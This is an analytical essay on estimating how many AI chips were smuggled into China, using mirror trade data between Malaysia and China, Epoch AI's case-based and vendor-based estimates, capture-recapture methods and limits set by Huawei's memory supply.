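Russia stopped publishing trade statistics in 2022, after it invaded Ukraine and most rich countries imposed sanctions. Economists then had only its partners' records to work from. Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov (2023), in *The Eurasian roundabout*, used monthly exports by product from January 2017 to December 2022 to look for European goods that reached Russia through Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. All three countries belong to a customs union with Russia, so goods can cross from them into Russia with very few checks.

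A rise in exports to Kazakhstan proves little by itself, because Kazakhstan's own demand might have grown. The economists therefore made three comparisons at once: exports to the neighbours against exports to the rest of the world, the months after the sanctions against the months before, and sanctioned products against others. They classed 2,182 product codes as wholly or partly sanctioned. Exports from the EU and Britain to Russia more than halved, and the fall was around 80% steeper for sanctioned goods. Exports of sanctioned goods to the three neighbours rose by 30% more than exports of other goods. The two groups of products had followed the same trend before March 2022, which makes a coincidence unlikely.

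The quantities were still modest. A large percentage rise in trade with a small country can be a small flow, and the extra sanctioned goods sent to the neighbours came to about 10% of what the EU and Britain had stopped sending to Russia directly, though the share was high for more than 200 product codes. Russia also openly bought more from China and Turkey, and those new supply routes took only two to four months to appear.

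Some of the goods may never have reached the neighbours. A lorry bound from Germany to Kazakhstan can drive into Russia and unload there. Germany will have recorded an export to Kazakhstan, but Kazakhstan never records the import. Chupilkin and colleagues found patterns that fit this explanation, and described such goods as "lost" in transit. They had weaker evidence that exporters relabelled sanctioned products as similar legal ones, although there was plenty of opportunity. For example, the EU's sanctions covered X-ray machines for non-medical uses but not dentists' X-ray machines, which have a neighbouring customs code.

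Onward shipments into Russia are harder to trace because countries in a customs union keep poor records of trade with each other. Earlier studies of sanctions-busting through neighbouring countries, reviewed by Chupilkin and colleagues, had mixed results. One study of small-arms embargoes found no unusual trade among the target's neighbours, while another found that EU food that Russia had banned after 2014 was entering through Belarus.

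### China's server imports from Malaysia

Export controls reverse the motives that Bhagwati described. The exporter now has much more reason to hide shipments than the importer does, so the import record should be the larger of the two. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz, September 2026) reports such a gap. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, a gap of $3.2 billion.

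The comparison is informative because a Chinese importer may have less reason to misdeclare chips than the exporter does. US export controls do not bind Chinese customs officers, and Epoch AI points out that selling controlled chips is not illegal within China. The importer also generally needs a truthful declaration to reclaim value-added tax and to buy the foreign currency to pay his supplier. The exporter in Malaysia, by contrast, risks US prosecution and the loss of his supply, and since July 2025 he has also needed a Malaysian permit.

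Freight and timing cannot explain much of the difference. According to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026), customs officers at Kuala Lumpur's airport seized 30 AI servers that October, worth an average of about $407,000 each. A server with eight AI chips weighs roughly 130 kg. Even at $10 per kilogram, flying one to China would cost $1,300, or 0.3% of its value. The flight takes hours and the comparison covers two years, so few servers can have been recorded as exports in one year and as imports in the next.

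Converting the $3.2 billion into H100e requires a price per H100e, and known smuggling cases provide several estimates. Epoch AI lists the value and compute involved in each case. Prosecutors allege that employees of the American server maker Supermicro diverted $2.5 billion of equipment, equal to about 141,000 H100e, or $17,700 per H100e. The chips apparently missing from the data centres of Megaspeed, the Singapore company under US investigation, are worth about $1.7 billion and equal to about 111,000 H100e, or $15,300 per H100e. The price is higher in cases that involved only H100s, because newer chips provide more compute per dollar.

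| Price taken from | Dollars per H100e | H100e if the whole gap is smuggled AI servers | H100e if half of it is |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Megaspeed (80% B200s) | 15,300 | 209,000 | 104,000 |
| Supermicro (50% B200s) | 17,700 | 180,000 | 90,000 |
| Sales inside China, mid-2025 | 22,700 | 141,000 | 70,000 |
| Cases with H100s only | 25,000 | 128,000 | 64,000 |

The usual reading would use the first two rows, which give 180,000 to 209,000 H100e. That is 27% to 32% of the 660,000 H100e that Epoch AI estimates smugglers brought into China by all routes through 2025. Adding this range to Epoch AI's estimate would probably count many of the same chips twice.

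The range depends on several assumptions, some of which look generous. The first is that the entire gap consists of AI servers concealed in Malaysia. The second is that the $0.6 billion in Malaysia's records matches part of China's $3.8 billion, so that one can be subtracted from the other. The third is that the Chinese importers declared something close to the manufacturer's price. Epoch AI puts Chinese grey market prices at 1.5 to 2 times that level, and if the importers declared what they had paid there, the range falls to between 90,000 and 139,000 H100e. If they understated the value to save tax, the range would rise.

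The mix of chips also affects the price per H100e. Both of the lower prices come from cases with many B200s, which smugglers could not get in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers moved 159,000 H100e in 2024, mostly H100s and similar chips, and 480,000 in 2025. At $25,000 per H100e in the first year and $17,700 in the second, about a third of the money went to the older generation. If spending on the Malaysian route was split the same way, its $3.2 billion bought about 164,000 H100e.

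The seized servers offer another check. At $407,000 each, $3.2 billion would buy about 7,900 of them. If each held eight B200s, at 2.5 H100e per chip, they would total 157,000 H100e. Malaysian officials have not named the chips in the seizure, so this only checks the order of magnitude. A fair central estimate is about 160,000 H100e, provided that the gap consists of smuggled AI servers.

### Other explanations for the gap

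No product code isolates AI chips. Complete servers usually fall under code 8471.50, which covers processing units of every kind, from a cheap office machine to a rack of B200s. Circuit boards carrying AI chips often fall under 8473.30, the code for computer parts, and bare processors have a separate code. The Federal Reserve (2026) publishes a monthly series of worldwide "AI-related" imports, which begins in January 2022 at about 24, a figure that must be in billions of dollars. Nvidia, which sold most of the world's AI chips, earned about $3.3 billion in revenue from data-centre products in the quarter that ended that month, or $1.1 billion a month. AI hardware must therefore have been a small part of the imports in the series.

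The codes have since become more useful. Nvidia's data-centre revenue is now more than thirty times as high, so AI servers make up much more of the trade the codes cover. A broad code makes a gap between the two countries' records hard to convert into a number of chips, but it cannot create the gap by itself, because honest traders would declare an ordinary server in both countries.

Customs offices could narrow this down with figures they already collect, since most record a weight or a number of units beside the value. If the missing $3.2 billion consists of machines worth an average of $400,000 each, they are almost certainly AI servers. If the average is $8,000, they are not, and it is more likely that a Malaysian factory's ordinary servers are reaching China through a dealer.

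Resale through dealers is the most plausible innocent cause of a gap between the two records. Suppose a firm in Penang sells servers to a company in Hong Kong, which sends them on to Shenzhen. Malaysia records an export to Hong Kong, which is a separate customs territory, while China records an import of Malaysian origin. Both records are truthful, but the whole value of the servers appears as a gap. If the servers contained restricted chips, the sale to Hong Kong still broke US export rules. An analyst can test whether resale explains a gap by adding Hong Kong to the mainland on both sides of the comparison, and doing the same with Singapore.

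Free trade zones cause a similar problem. Under United Nations guidelines, a country's import and export totals exclude goods that merely pass through it. A server might travel from Taiwan to the free zone at Kuala Lumpur's airport and then to China without appearing in Malaysia's trade figures. The Chinese importer should declare Taiwan as the origin but may well write Malaysia, through carelessness or because the supplier's invoice lists it. The gap between the Chinese and Malaysian records would then include smuggled chips even though nobody had falsified a Malaysian export form.

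Some traders do falsify their customs declarations. The sender of the 30 seized servers had declared them as electric components. *Malaysia seized $12 million in AI servers* (Popular AI, 2026) adds that they had arrived from another Asian country under a single air waybill and were waiting in a free-zone warehouse to leave for a third country. Officials have not named the destination. If such a shipment went to China and the importer described it correctly, Malaysia would record components and China would record servers. Alongside the gap in servers, Malaysia's records would then show more components going to China than China's records showed arriving. An analyst could look for that surplus, but Malaysia exports so many ordinary components to China that $3.2 billion over two years would be hard to detect.

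Taiwan's export figures make the smuggling explanation easier to believe, because they show that Malaysia received enough servers to divert. Taiwan's exports of computer systems to Malaysia rose from $3.4 million in March 2023 to $402 million a year later and $1.87 billion in March 2025, according to Tom's Hardware, which credits the compute-policy researcher Lennart Heim with spotting the jump. Shipments in March 2025 alone were worth more than half of the two-year gap between Malaysia and China, so smugglers would have needed only a small part of the inflow. But the surge also has a lawful explanation, since Malaysia was building large data centres and buyers were rushing to order ahead of a US rule that would have limited sales to many countries.

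Fisman and Wei's approach suggests a better way to test whether smuggling explains the gap. If people hid servers because of the export controls, the gap should widen when the controls tighten, as they did in October 2023 and April 2025. It should be small for printers and keyboards, which nobody needs to hide, and for Malaysia's server trade with countries such as Germany. If the gap with Germany were also 80%, that would suggest that Malaysia keeps poor records of server exports. Until somebody publishes comparisons like these, the Malaysian gap is good evidence of large-scale smuggling but weak evidence of the exact amount. Juniewicz describes the pattern as "consistent with" smuggling, which seems about right.

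### Where the world's AI chips end up

Customs records can also help estimate how much AI compute is in each country. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* introduces the AI Chip Imports explorer, a database that Lucio Melito and Isabel Juniewicz launched in October 2026. The database combines customs records from around the world with data on domestic production. By its estimate, 72% of all AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes for itself.

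Any count of this type rests on a simple balance for each country:

chips that stay = domestic production + imports − exports

The balance has to be counted in chips, because a balance in dollars is misleading. Suppose a factory in Mexico imports $300 million of circuit boards with AI chips on them, builds them into servers and exports the servers to Texas for $400 million. Measured in dollars, Mexico exported $100 million more AI hardware than it imported, even though the same number of chips entered and left. To convert dollars to chips, the estimator needs a price per chip for each type of product and each period, so the uncertainty about prices in the Malaysian case applies to every trade route.

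The 10% figure assigns chips to the country where they are located, so chips that Chinese companies rent or own in Johor count as Malaysian. It is therefore not comparable with Epoch AI's earlier 5%, which counted only openly bought chips and assigned them by owner. The closest comparison is ChinaTalk's total excluding remote capacity, which was 9.1% of the world's compute at the end of 2025.

ChinaTalk's figures also give a rough idea of whether customs records pick up smuggled chips. Without smuggling, the Chinese share falls to 6.8%. The difference between that and 10% is 3.2 percentage points, or about 640,000 H100e out of 20 million, which is close to Epoch AI's separate smuggling estimate of 660,000. The match is only weak evidence, because the explorer came out ten months after the date of the other figures and one of its two makers also wrote the smuggling estimate. "About 10%" could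 also mean anything from 9.5% to 10.5%, which changes the result by up to 100,000 H100e in either direction. Still, a location-based count that missed all smuggled chips should have come out nearer 7%.

Customs data can capture servers in buildings nobody has found, because a server that passes through customs enters the import figures even if its owner never discloses it. The main alternative is to list known computing clusters and add up their compute. The Federal Reserve has charted China's compute this way, using Epoch AI's data on verified systems, but cautions that the Chinese total should be treated as a lower bound because coverage is limited and the country is opaque.

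The explorer is weaker on chips made in China, since these never cross a border and their number has to come from estimates of factory output. If ChinaTalk is right that domestic production was about 900,000 H100e by the end of 2025, customs data miss nearly half of the compute in China. An error of a third in that production estimate would move China's share by 1.5 percentage points.

### When both records are false or missing

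The Malaysian comparison depended on Chinese importers having little reason to misdeclare servers, but they increasingly do have one. Beijing restricted imports of Nvidia's H20 in 2025 and of the H200 in 2026, so a company that brings in Nvidia servers against its government's wishes now has a reason to mislabel them at the Chinese border too. If both sides declare "electronic components", the two records match and the gap is zero. An analyst who saw the Malaysian gap shrink after 2025 could not tell whether smuggling had fallen or smugglers had started misdeclaring goods at both borders.

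The Chinese government could also stop publishing the figures. North Korea has long released no trade statistics, so KOTRA, South Korea's trade-promotion agency, compiles the country's trade from the records of its partners, above all China. This method fails when the partner also withholds data. Chinese customs have reported almost no crude oil exports to North Korea since 2014, although outside analysts believe that a pipeline still delivers around half a million tonnes a year. They base that estimate on the pipeline and on how much fuel the North Korean economy burns.

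Individual shipping documents are sometimes available when national totals are not. Commercial data firms collect customs declarations from countries that release them, and investigators search these for product and company names. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million, or 0.4% of the Malaysian gap. They averaged $268,000 each, less than the price of one of the servers seized in Kuala Lumpur. Unlike national totals, documents like these can prove that a particular company moved a particular chip, but searching them reveals only smugglers who described their goods more or less accurately.

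Malaysia's permit system may produce better data. A company must apply for a permit at least 30 days before exporting high-performance American chips or sending them through the country. Popular AI reports that the form asks for the chip model, destination, end user and intended use, and that the rules apply inside free zones. A government with access to those forms could count chips directly, without using product codes or converting prices. It would still miss anyone who did not apply, such as the sender of the 30 servers.

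The last resort is to use the records of a country further up the supply chain that has no part in the deception. Nearly all advanced AI chips outside China come from factories in Taiwan, as do many of the servers. If Malaysia and China both falsified their records, Taiwan would still have records of its exports to Malaysia. An estimator could convert those exports to a number of chips, then subtract the chips found in Malaysian data centres and any that Malaysia had openly re-exported. The remainder would include the smuggled chips, but also chips in servers that were still in their crates or in data centres that nobody had visited. Taiwan's records would not show which country the smuggled chips had gone to.

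## Estimating smuggled chips from the cases that come to light

Smugglers who deceive two customs offices can still be caught later, when a prosecutor reads their messages or an inspector finds dummy servers in a warehouse. Known cases are only part of the total, but an estimator can scale them up by judging what share they represent. Epoch AI used this method to estimate that 660,000 H100e had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, about four times what the gap between Malaysian and Chinese customs records would account for.

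### Two ways to count what nobody sees

The usual calculation for hidden activity is short:

total = known cases × share of them that are genuine ÷ detection rate

Suppose investigators have heard of 1,000 smuggled chips, expect 80% of the allegations to hold up, and think they find a quarter of all smuggling. The estimate is 1,000 × 0.8 ÷ 0.25 = 3,200 chips.

The detection rate is hard to estimate because measuring it directly would require knowing the total number of smuggled chips. Tax authorities estimate theirs by auditing a random sample of returns far more thoroughly than usual and comparing the results with ordinary audits. Nobody can audit a random sample of Chinese data centres, so Epoch AI bases its estimate on detection rates for other crimes. It cites 25% for tax evasion and 33% for corporate fraud, and uses a median of about 25% for chips. It thinks investigators find a larger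 share of smuggled chips than of some other illicit goods, because catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier deliveries.

Capture–recapture, a method from ecology, estimates the detection rate from the data. An ecologist catches 100 fish in a lake, marks them and puts them back. A week later she catches 80, and 20 of them have marks. A quarter of the second catch was also in the first, so the first catch was probably about a quarter of the lake's fish, and the lake holds about 400. In general, if one list has n₁ entries, another has n₂, and m entries appear on both,

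N = n₁ × n₂ ÷ m

The method also works with lists of people. In 2014 the statistician Bernard Silverman compared lists of suspected modern slavery victims kept by British police forces, charities and other bodies. Together the lists named 2,744 people for 2013. He used the overlaps to estimate a true total of 10,000 to 13,000, so the lists had included between a fifth and just over a quarter of the victims.

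The formula assumes that being on one list does not change a chip's chance of being on the other. This is doubtful for smuggling, because reporters and prosecutors read each other's work. Suppose indictments cover 10,000 chips, newspapers cover 8,000, and 2,000 are in both. The formula gives a total of 40,000 smuggled chips. But if reporters found 1,000 of the shared chips by following up the indictments, they found only 7,000 independently, of which 1,000 were also in the indictments. The estimate should then be 70,000.

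### Epoch AI's list of diverted chips

Epoch AI made two estimates, one of chips leaving the legitimate supply chain outside China and one of chips on sale inside it. Every smuggled chip has to pass through both stages, so in theory the two totals should be about the same.

The diversion estimate starts from indictments and press investigations covering 2024 and 2025. Two cases make up almost 90% of it.

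| Case | Chips | H100e | Share of H100e |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supermicro | 80,000 | 141,000 | 50% |
| Megaspeed | 50,000 | 111,000 | 39% |
| Ten smaller cases | 27,000 | 30,000 | 11% |
| Total | 157,000 | 282,000 | 100% |

The list leaves out attempts known to have failed, some of which were large. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) describes three business partners accused of ordering 750 servers for $170 million through phony buyers in Thailand. One company's compliance checks stopped the sale.

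Epoch AI assumes that about 80% of the reporting is accurate (90% interval 61% to 94%) and that the detection rate is 24.5%. With no other adjustment, that gives

282,000 × 0.8 ÷ 0.245 ≈ 920,000 H100e

The published median is much lower, at 530,000 (90% interval 180,000 to 1.6 million), because Epoch AI also discounts individual cases. It assumes that 50–100% of the $2.5 billion of Supermicro equipment and 0–100% of Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips reached China. Using the midpoints of those ranges reduces the alleged total from 282,000 to about 191,000 H100e and the estimate to about 620,000. Discounting the smaller cases, or giving more weight to the lower ends of the ranges, would account for the remaining difference.

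Multiplying 530,000 by 0.245 gives about 130,000 H100e, which is in effect the model's figure for compute that is both known and genuine. The table shows the estimate at other detection rates.

| Detection rate | With the 20% discount only | With case-by-case discounts too |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 2.26 million | 1.3 million |
| 24.5% | 920,000 | 530,000 |
| 60% | 376,000 | 216,000 |
| 80% | 282,000 | 162,000 |

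Errors at the low end change the estimate most. Lowering the figure from 24.5% to 10% adds about 770,000 H100e to the discounted estimate, while raising it to 80% removes only about 370,000.

Epoch AI gives the 90% interval for the detection rate as 10% to 80% in the main text but 10% to 60% in a footnote. The model probably used the footnote's interval, because the lower end of the published estimate is 180,000. A detection rate of 80% would by itself bring the estimate down to 162,000, and the other uncertainties should push the lower end further down. The median rate is about 25% in both places, so the discrepancy hardly affects the central estimate.

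A more serious problem is that the estimate applies one detection rate to cases of every size. Dividing by 0.245 means assuming that for every scheme investigators found, about three more of the same size are still hidden. That is easy to believe of a merchant with a few hundred chips, but there can't be three more companies the size of Megaspeed, which C4ADS, citing Bloomberg and the New York Times, describes as the largest importer of Nvidia hardware in Southeast Asia.

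Suppose instead that investigators find 60% of the volume in huge schemes and 10% of the volume in small ones. With the midpoint discounts, the total is about 455,000 H100e, or about 695,000 if they find only 5% of the volume in small schemes. Either way, the ten smaller cases account for more than half of the estimate, although they involve only a tenth of the known chips.

The detection rate also depends on how much effort goes into finding smuggled chips. Grunewald and Fist (2025) report in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), that a single US export control officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. The Bureau of Industry and Security spent $55 million on enforcement in 2024. Gerut reports that Congress has since approved another $44 million to fight illicit technology exports.

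The detection rate also depends on when the cases are counted. Prosecutors say the Supermicro scheme began around October 2023, but they did not bring charges until March 2026. Many schemes from 2025 are presumably still under investigation. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reported charges against a Chinese national over 917 smuggled servers. If each held eight B200s, they would add about 18,000 H100e to the known cases. Adding them while keeping the rate at 24.5% would raise the estimated total by about 60,000 H100e. That would be a mistake if the chips were smuggled before 2026, because the original estimate already allowed for smuggling that had not yet come to light. Finding it later should mostly raise the detection rate.

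### Where the Supermicro and Megaspeed cases stand

Prosecutors in the Supermicro case charged co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw, Ruei-Tsang Chang, a sales manager in Taiwan, and Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor. Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Liaw has pleaded not guilty. The court has moved his trial from November to March 2027, according to Patel's *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (2026). Supermicro is not a defendant. It has dismissed Sun and cut ties with Liaw and Chang.

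Prosecutors in Taiwan have also indicted nine people, reportedly including an Nvidia manager and two Supermicro employees, for allegedly helping to forge documents, according to an Ars Technica report quoted in Slashdot's *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China* (2026).

Sun's plea makes it very likely that the scheme existed, but it doesn't show how many chips reached China. The US indictment gives a figure only for servers that arrived in April and May 2025, worth $510 million. At $17,700 per H100e, the average for the whole case, that is about 29,000 H100e, or a fifth of the amount in Epoch AI's table. According to the indictment, the front company sent most of its servers on to China, which supports Epoch AI's decision to start its range at half.

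The evidence on Megaspeed is weaker because it relies on the difference between two counts. Bloomberg reported that the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, while Nvidia's inspectors had catalogued the equivalent of about 86,000 at its sites. The other 50,000 or so could be in China or in a warehouse that nobody had inspected.

Nvidia disputes that any chips were missing. Stanciuc (2026), in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*, recounts Nvidia's statements to Bloomberg. In November 2025, Nvidia said its checks had found everything in place. In December, it said it had inspected more warehouses containing the hardware reported missing, but it did not give a chip count. Two of the eight data-centre operators that Nvidia said it had visited told Bloomberg they had no Megaspeed hardware.

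Bloomberg later found that the count Nvidia gave US officials of chips sold to Megaspeed through hardware partners was 50,000 too low. If these are the same 50,000 chips, the two accounts may be compatible. Nvidia would have expected 86,000 chips and found them, while Bloomberg expected 136,000. This is a guess, but it illustrates how an inventory check can miss chips that are absent from the sales record.

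The Express Tribune's *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports* (2026) reports that the US Commerce and Justice departments have since confirmed in a joint statement that they are investigating the company. Commerce opened its inquiry in 2024 and inspected the Singapore office in June 2025, after which Justice took the lead in a criminal investigation. Nvidia put Megaspeed on a "no sell" list the same month. Malaysian trade records show that the company still imported at least 17,544 of Nvidia's GB300 chips that November, equal to about 44,000 H100e. The imports do not show that any of those chips went on to China.

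The US departments referred to criminal conduct that "may have occurred", and no charges against Megaspeed itself have been reported. But the US government has put Megaspeed's Malaysian unit, Speedmatrix, on a trade blacklist, and the data-centre company DayOne then cut ties with it, according to Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* (2026). Megaspeed has announced an audit of its inventory.

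Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026) carries a Bloomberg report that two Chinese firms installed Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre linked to Megaspeed's founder. If investigators traced those chips to Megaspeed, Epoch AI could no longer allow for the possibility that none of the missing chips reached China. Megaspeed alone could nearly double the diversion estimate. With the midpoint discount for Supermicro and a detection rate of 24.5%, the estimate is about 440,000 H100e if Megaspeed diverted nothing and about 810,000 if it diverted all 50,000 chips.

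Responding more generally to reports of smuggling, Nvidia told Gerut that "unlawful diversion is a recipe for failure" because it does not service or support diverted systems, and that its own due diligence had led to prosecutions. A lack of support could well keep some smuggled servers out of use, though it wouldn't reduce the number that crossed the border. An estimate of China's working compute should allow for that possibility.

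### Counting the sellers inside China

Epoch AI's resale estimate multiplies the number of vendors by the number of chips each one sells. It takes most of its inputs from Grunewald and Fist. In July 2024 the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors advertising banned Nvidia chips in China and made direct contact with 25 of them. Some of the others might have had nothing to sell, and large dealers might not advertise, so Grunewald and Fist allowed for 38 to 150 vendors. They put average sales at 17 to 1,000 chips a month per vendor, or 204 to 12,000 a year.

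The middle of each range, on a logarithmic scale, is about 75 vendors and 1,565 chips. Epoch AI adds that sellers of this kind handle only about 82% of smuggled chips, because some buyers arrange their own shipments. A rough figure for 2024 is therefore

75 × 1,565 ÷ 0.82 ≈ 143,000 chips

A few very large sellers pull the average above 1,565, so a full simulation gives a higher number. The simulation also needs an assumption about how much the vendors' sales rise and fall together. If all 75 vendors get the same random volume, one high draw makes every vendor a very large seller, and the range becomes far too wide. Drawing a separate volume for each vendor makes the range too narrow, because the highs and lows cancel out. Epoch AI makes part of the variation common to all vendors.

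Fewer journalists counted vendors in 2025, so Epoch AI widened its range for the number of vendors to between 20 and 200. It also raised the upper limit on each vendor's sales for April to July, when the United States had banned the H20, because the Financial Times reported that one vendor, Gate of the Era, sold almost $400 million of chips in that period.

Grunewald and Fist tried a cruder check by searching three Chinese websites for banned chips. They found 57 listings for servers and 75 for individual cards. Where sellers stated their stock, it averaged about 1,200 chips for servers and 400 for cards:

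57 × 1,200 + 75 × 400 = 98,400 chips

This figure is close to a Chinese start-up founder's guess in 2024 that China had more than 100,000 H100s. But several sellers may have been advertising the same chips, and Grunewald and Fist think some listings were probably fake. The figure also counts chips on offer at one time, which could be far more or far less than the number sold in a year.

### Combining the two and comparing them with earlier work

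The resale estimate was 700,000 H100e (90% interval 230,000 to 2.3 million), compared with 530,000 for diversion. Epoch AI combined them by repeatedly drawing a value from each distribution and taking a weighted average, with more weight on diversion. The combined estimate had a median of 660,000 (90% interval 290,000 to 1.6 million).

The result is nearer to 700,000, even though the other estimate has more weight, because both distributions have long upper tails. One very high draw can raise an average a lot, while a low draw cannot lower it much. Averaging also narrows the interval, which is justified only if the two estimates' errors are independent. Some other ways of pooling the estimates do not assume this.

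The main earlier estimates are from CNAS for 2024 and ChinaTalk for 2025. Epoch AI puts them beside its own:

| | CNAS and ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chips, 2024 | 136,000 | 169,000 |
| Chips, 2025 | 216,000 | 280,000 |
| H100e, 2024 | 103,000 | 159,000 |
| H100e, 2025 | 312,000 | 480,000 |
| H100e, both years | 452,000 | 663,000 |

Nearly half of the difference in H100e comes from different assumptions about the mix of chips. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes that 83% of smuggled chips were H100s or H200s, while CNAS assumes about 67%, with more of the older A100s. For 2025, Epoch AI assumes that about half were B200s or B300s, each worth around 2.5 H100e, because the Financial Times described the B200 as the most widely available model on the grey market.

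The first column does not add up exactly because ChinaTalk's total of 452,000 counts each chip from 2024 as one H100e. Epoch AI converts the same chips to 103,000 H100e, which would make ChinaTalk's total about 415,000.

Each of the three estimates falls well within the others' intervals, but this is weak confirmation because the estimates are far from independent. ChinaTalk built on CNAS's figure for 2024, and Epoch AI reused CNAS's vendor model for half of its calculation. If the Wall Street Journal had counted 35 distributors in 2024 instead of 70, all three totals would probably be lower.

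The CNAS estimate also calls for caution because it has changed so much. In October 2023, Grunewald and Fist gave even odds that smugglers would move more than 12,500 chips in 2024 if they made a concerted effort. Twenty months later, after several newspapers had investigated smuggling, their median for the same year was about 140,000, more than eleven times as high.

Their later model also gave only a 20% chance that smugglers were setting up real cloud companies as fronts, buying chips in bulk and sending part of them to China. If three such companies each bought 32,000 chips and diverted 70% of them, they would send about 67,000 to China. Megaspeed is suspected of a very similar scheme. If the allegations are true, this route, which CNAS thought unlikely in 2024, was already becoming one of the largest.

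### What a second list would have to record

Epoch AI's two tables of cases look like the two lists that capture–recapture needs. The diversion table has 282,000 H100e. The resale table has about 53,200, made up of 44,000 from the Financial Times's report of $1 billion in sales during the H20 ban and 9,200 from five smaller cases. Those five also appear in the diversion table. If nothing else overlaps,

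282,000 × 53,200 ÷ 9,200 ≈ 1.6 million H100e

But Epoch AI does not know how many of the Financial Times's chips came from the Supermicro scheme. If all 44,000 came from cases in the diversion table, the overlap is 53,200 and the formula gives 282,000, which is the known total. If none did, the overlap is 9,200 and the estimate is nearly six times as high. The 9,200 is also a poor measure of chance overlap, because investigations that covered both the diversion and the sale put those cases in both tables.

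Serial numbers would solve the matching problem. Each list would need the serial number and model of every chip or server, where and when somebody saw it, and how it came to light. Companies can already do some of this matching. AsiaOne's *Taiwan's Gigabyte traces banned Nvidia chips reportedly in China to Malaysian customer* (2026) reports that the server maker Gigabyte matched the serial numbers of servers reportedly found in Shanghai to shipments it had made to a Malaysian customer in late 2025.

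One match of this kind identifies a route, but investigators could use a few hundred to measure the detection rate. Suppose they collected serial numbers from a broad sample of banned servers in China and asked the makers to identify the buyers. If a quarter of the servers had been sold to buyers in Epoch AI's table, the table would cover about a quarter of the smuggling. The sample would have to be independent of the known cases, so it couldn't include servers that reporters found by investigating a company already under suspicion.

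Grunewald and Fist have drafted a US rule that would create much of the necessary record. Anyone who moved or sold more than 100 controlled chips abroad within three months would have to report each serial number, the new owner, the address and the dates. Smugglers would not file honest reports, but the last honest owner would, so a chip found in Shanghai could be traced to whoever bought it from that owner. The rule would require the most tamper-resistant number on the device, which matters because stickers can be removed. Patel says surveillance footage allegedly shows Sun and another man using a hair dryer to remove serial-number stickers, which they then put on dummy servers.

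Public records in China contain far less. C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026) covers contracts from July 2025 to mid-January 2026 in which universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million. The chips were often buried in large orders for other equipment. CAICT, the academy under China's industry ministry, ordered four A100s. Not all of these purchases prove recent smuggling, since Chinese firms could legally import A100s until October 2022 and a dealer may have been selling old stock.

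The 50 shipments that C4ADS found in trade data were worth $13.4 million, or about 540 H100e at $25,000 each. Adding the 56 chips brings the total to under 0.1% of Epoch AI's estimate. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the flow, because it counted only chips that documents named explicitly. Dividing its total by Epoch AI's detection rate of 24.5% would give about 2,400 H100e, less than half the 5,600 that a single smuggler allegedly moved in one small case in the diversion table. A detection rate applies only to the kind of search it was estimated for, and searching documents for chip names finds far less than prosecutors with subpoenas do.

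Costello (2026), for the data company WireScreen, analysed a second set of more than 3,800 Chinese military and government procurement records and traced 374 companies that supplied Nvidia chips. Someone could match these records against C4ADS's contracts by buyer, date and chip model, then estimate the total from the overlap. But both lists come from published government purchasing, so a contract that is easy to find in one search is probably easy to find in the other. This would increase the overlap and make the estimated total too low. The estimate would also leave out private companies that buy smuggled chips through brokers, because they publish no tenders and cannot appear on either list.

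## Estimating domestic chip production from factory inputs and serial numbers

Customs records and smuggling cases do not cover the chips that China makes for itself, which provide about half of the compute that Chinese organisations own, according to ChinaTalk's figures. Huawei makes most of these chips and does not publish how many Ascend AI chips it produces. But it needs processors and memory to make them, and it bought much of both from foreign companies whose sales are easier to trace.

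### The scarcest input sets a ceiling

An AI chip is a package of several pieces of silicon. A factory prints dozens of processor dies on a round wafer and cuts them apart. These dies do the arithmetic, and stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) dies supply them with data. Advanced packaging joins the processor dies and memory stacks through an interposer, a thin base with thousands of fine wires. Huawei's Ascend 910C, its best chip of 2025, has two processor dies and eight 16-gigabyte memory stacks, while the older 910B has one processor die and four stacks.

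If a maker cannot replace one input with another, the scarcest one limits output:

maximum output = packaging yield × min(supply of each input ÷ amount per chip)

Packaging yield, the share of assembled packages that work, can be low even when each step is reliable. Assembling a 910C requires attaching ten pieces, and if each attachment succeeds 96.5% of the time, only 70% of packages work.

Memory is the scarcest input for Huawei. According to Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a report by the research firm SemiAnalysis, Samsung sold 11.4 million HBM stacks directly to China. It shipped about 7 million of them in December 2024, between the announcement of US controls on HBM and the date when exporters had to comply. With a yield of 70%, those 7 million stacks would be enough for

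7,000,000 ÷ 8 × 0.7 ≈ 612,000 Ascend 910Cs

The table varies both inputs. The 2 million figure is Patel and colleagues' forecast of 2026 production by the Chinese memory maker CXMT, and the 13 million is their total for foreign HBM from all suppliers.

| Memory stacks | 50% yield | 70% yield | 80% yield | No losses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 million | 125,000 | 175,000 | 200,000 | 250,000 |
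| 7 million | 438,000 | 613,000 | 700,000 | 875,000 |
| 13 million | 813,000 | 1.14 million | 1.3 million | 1.63 million |

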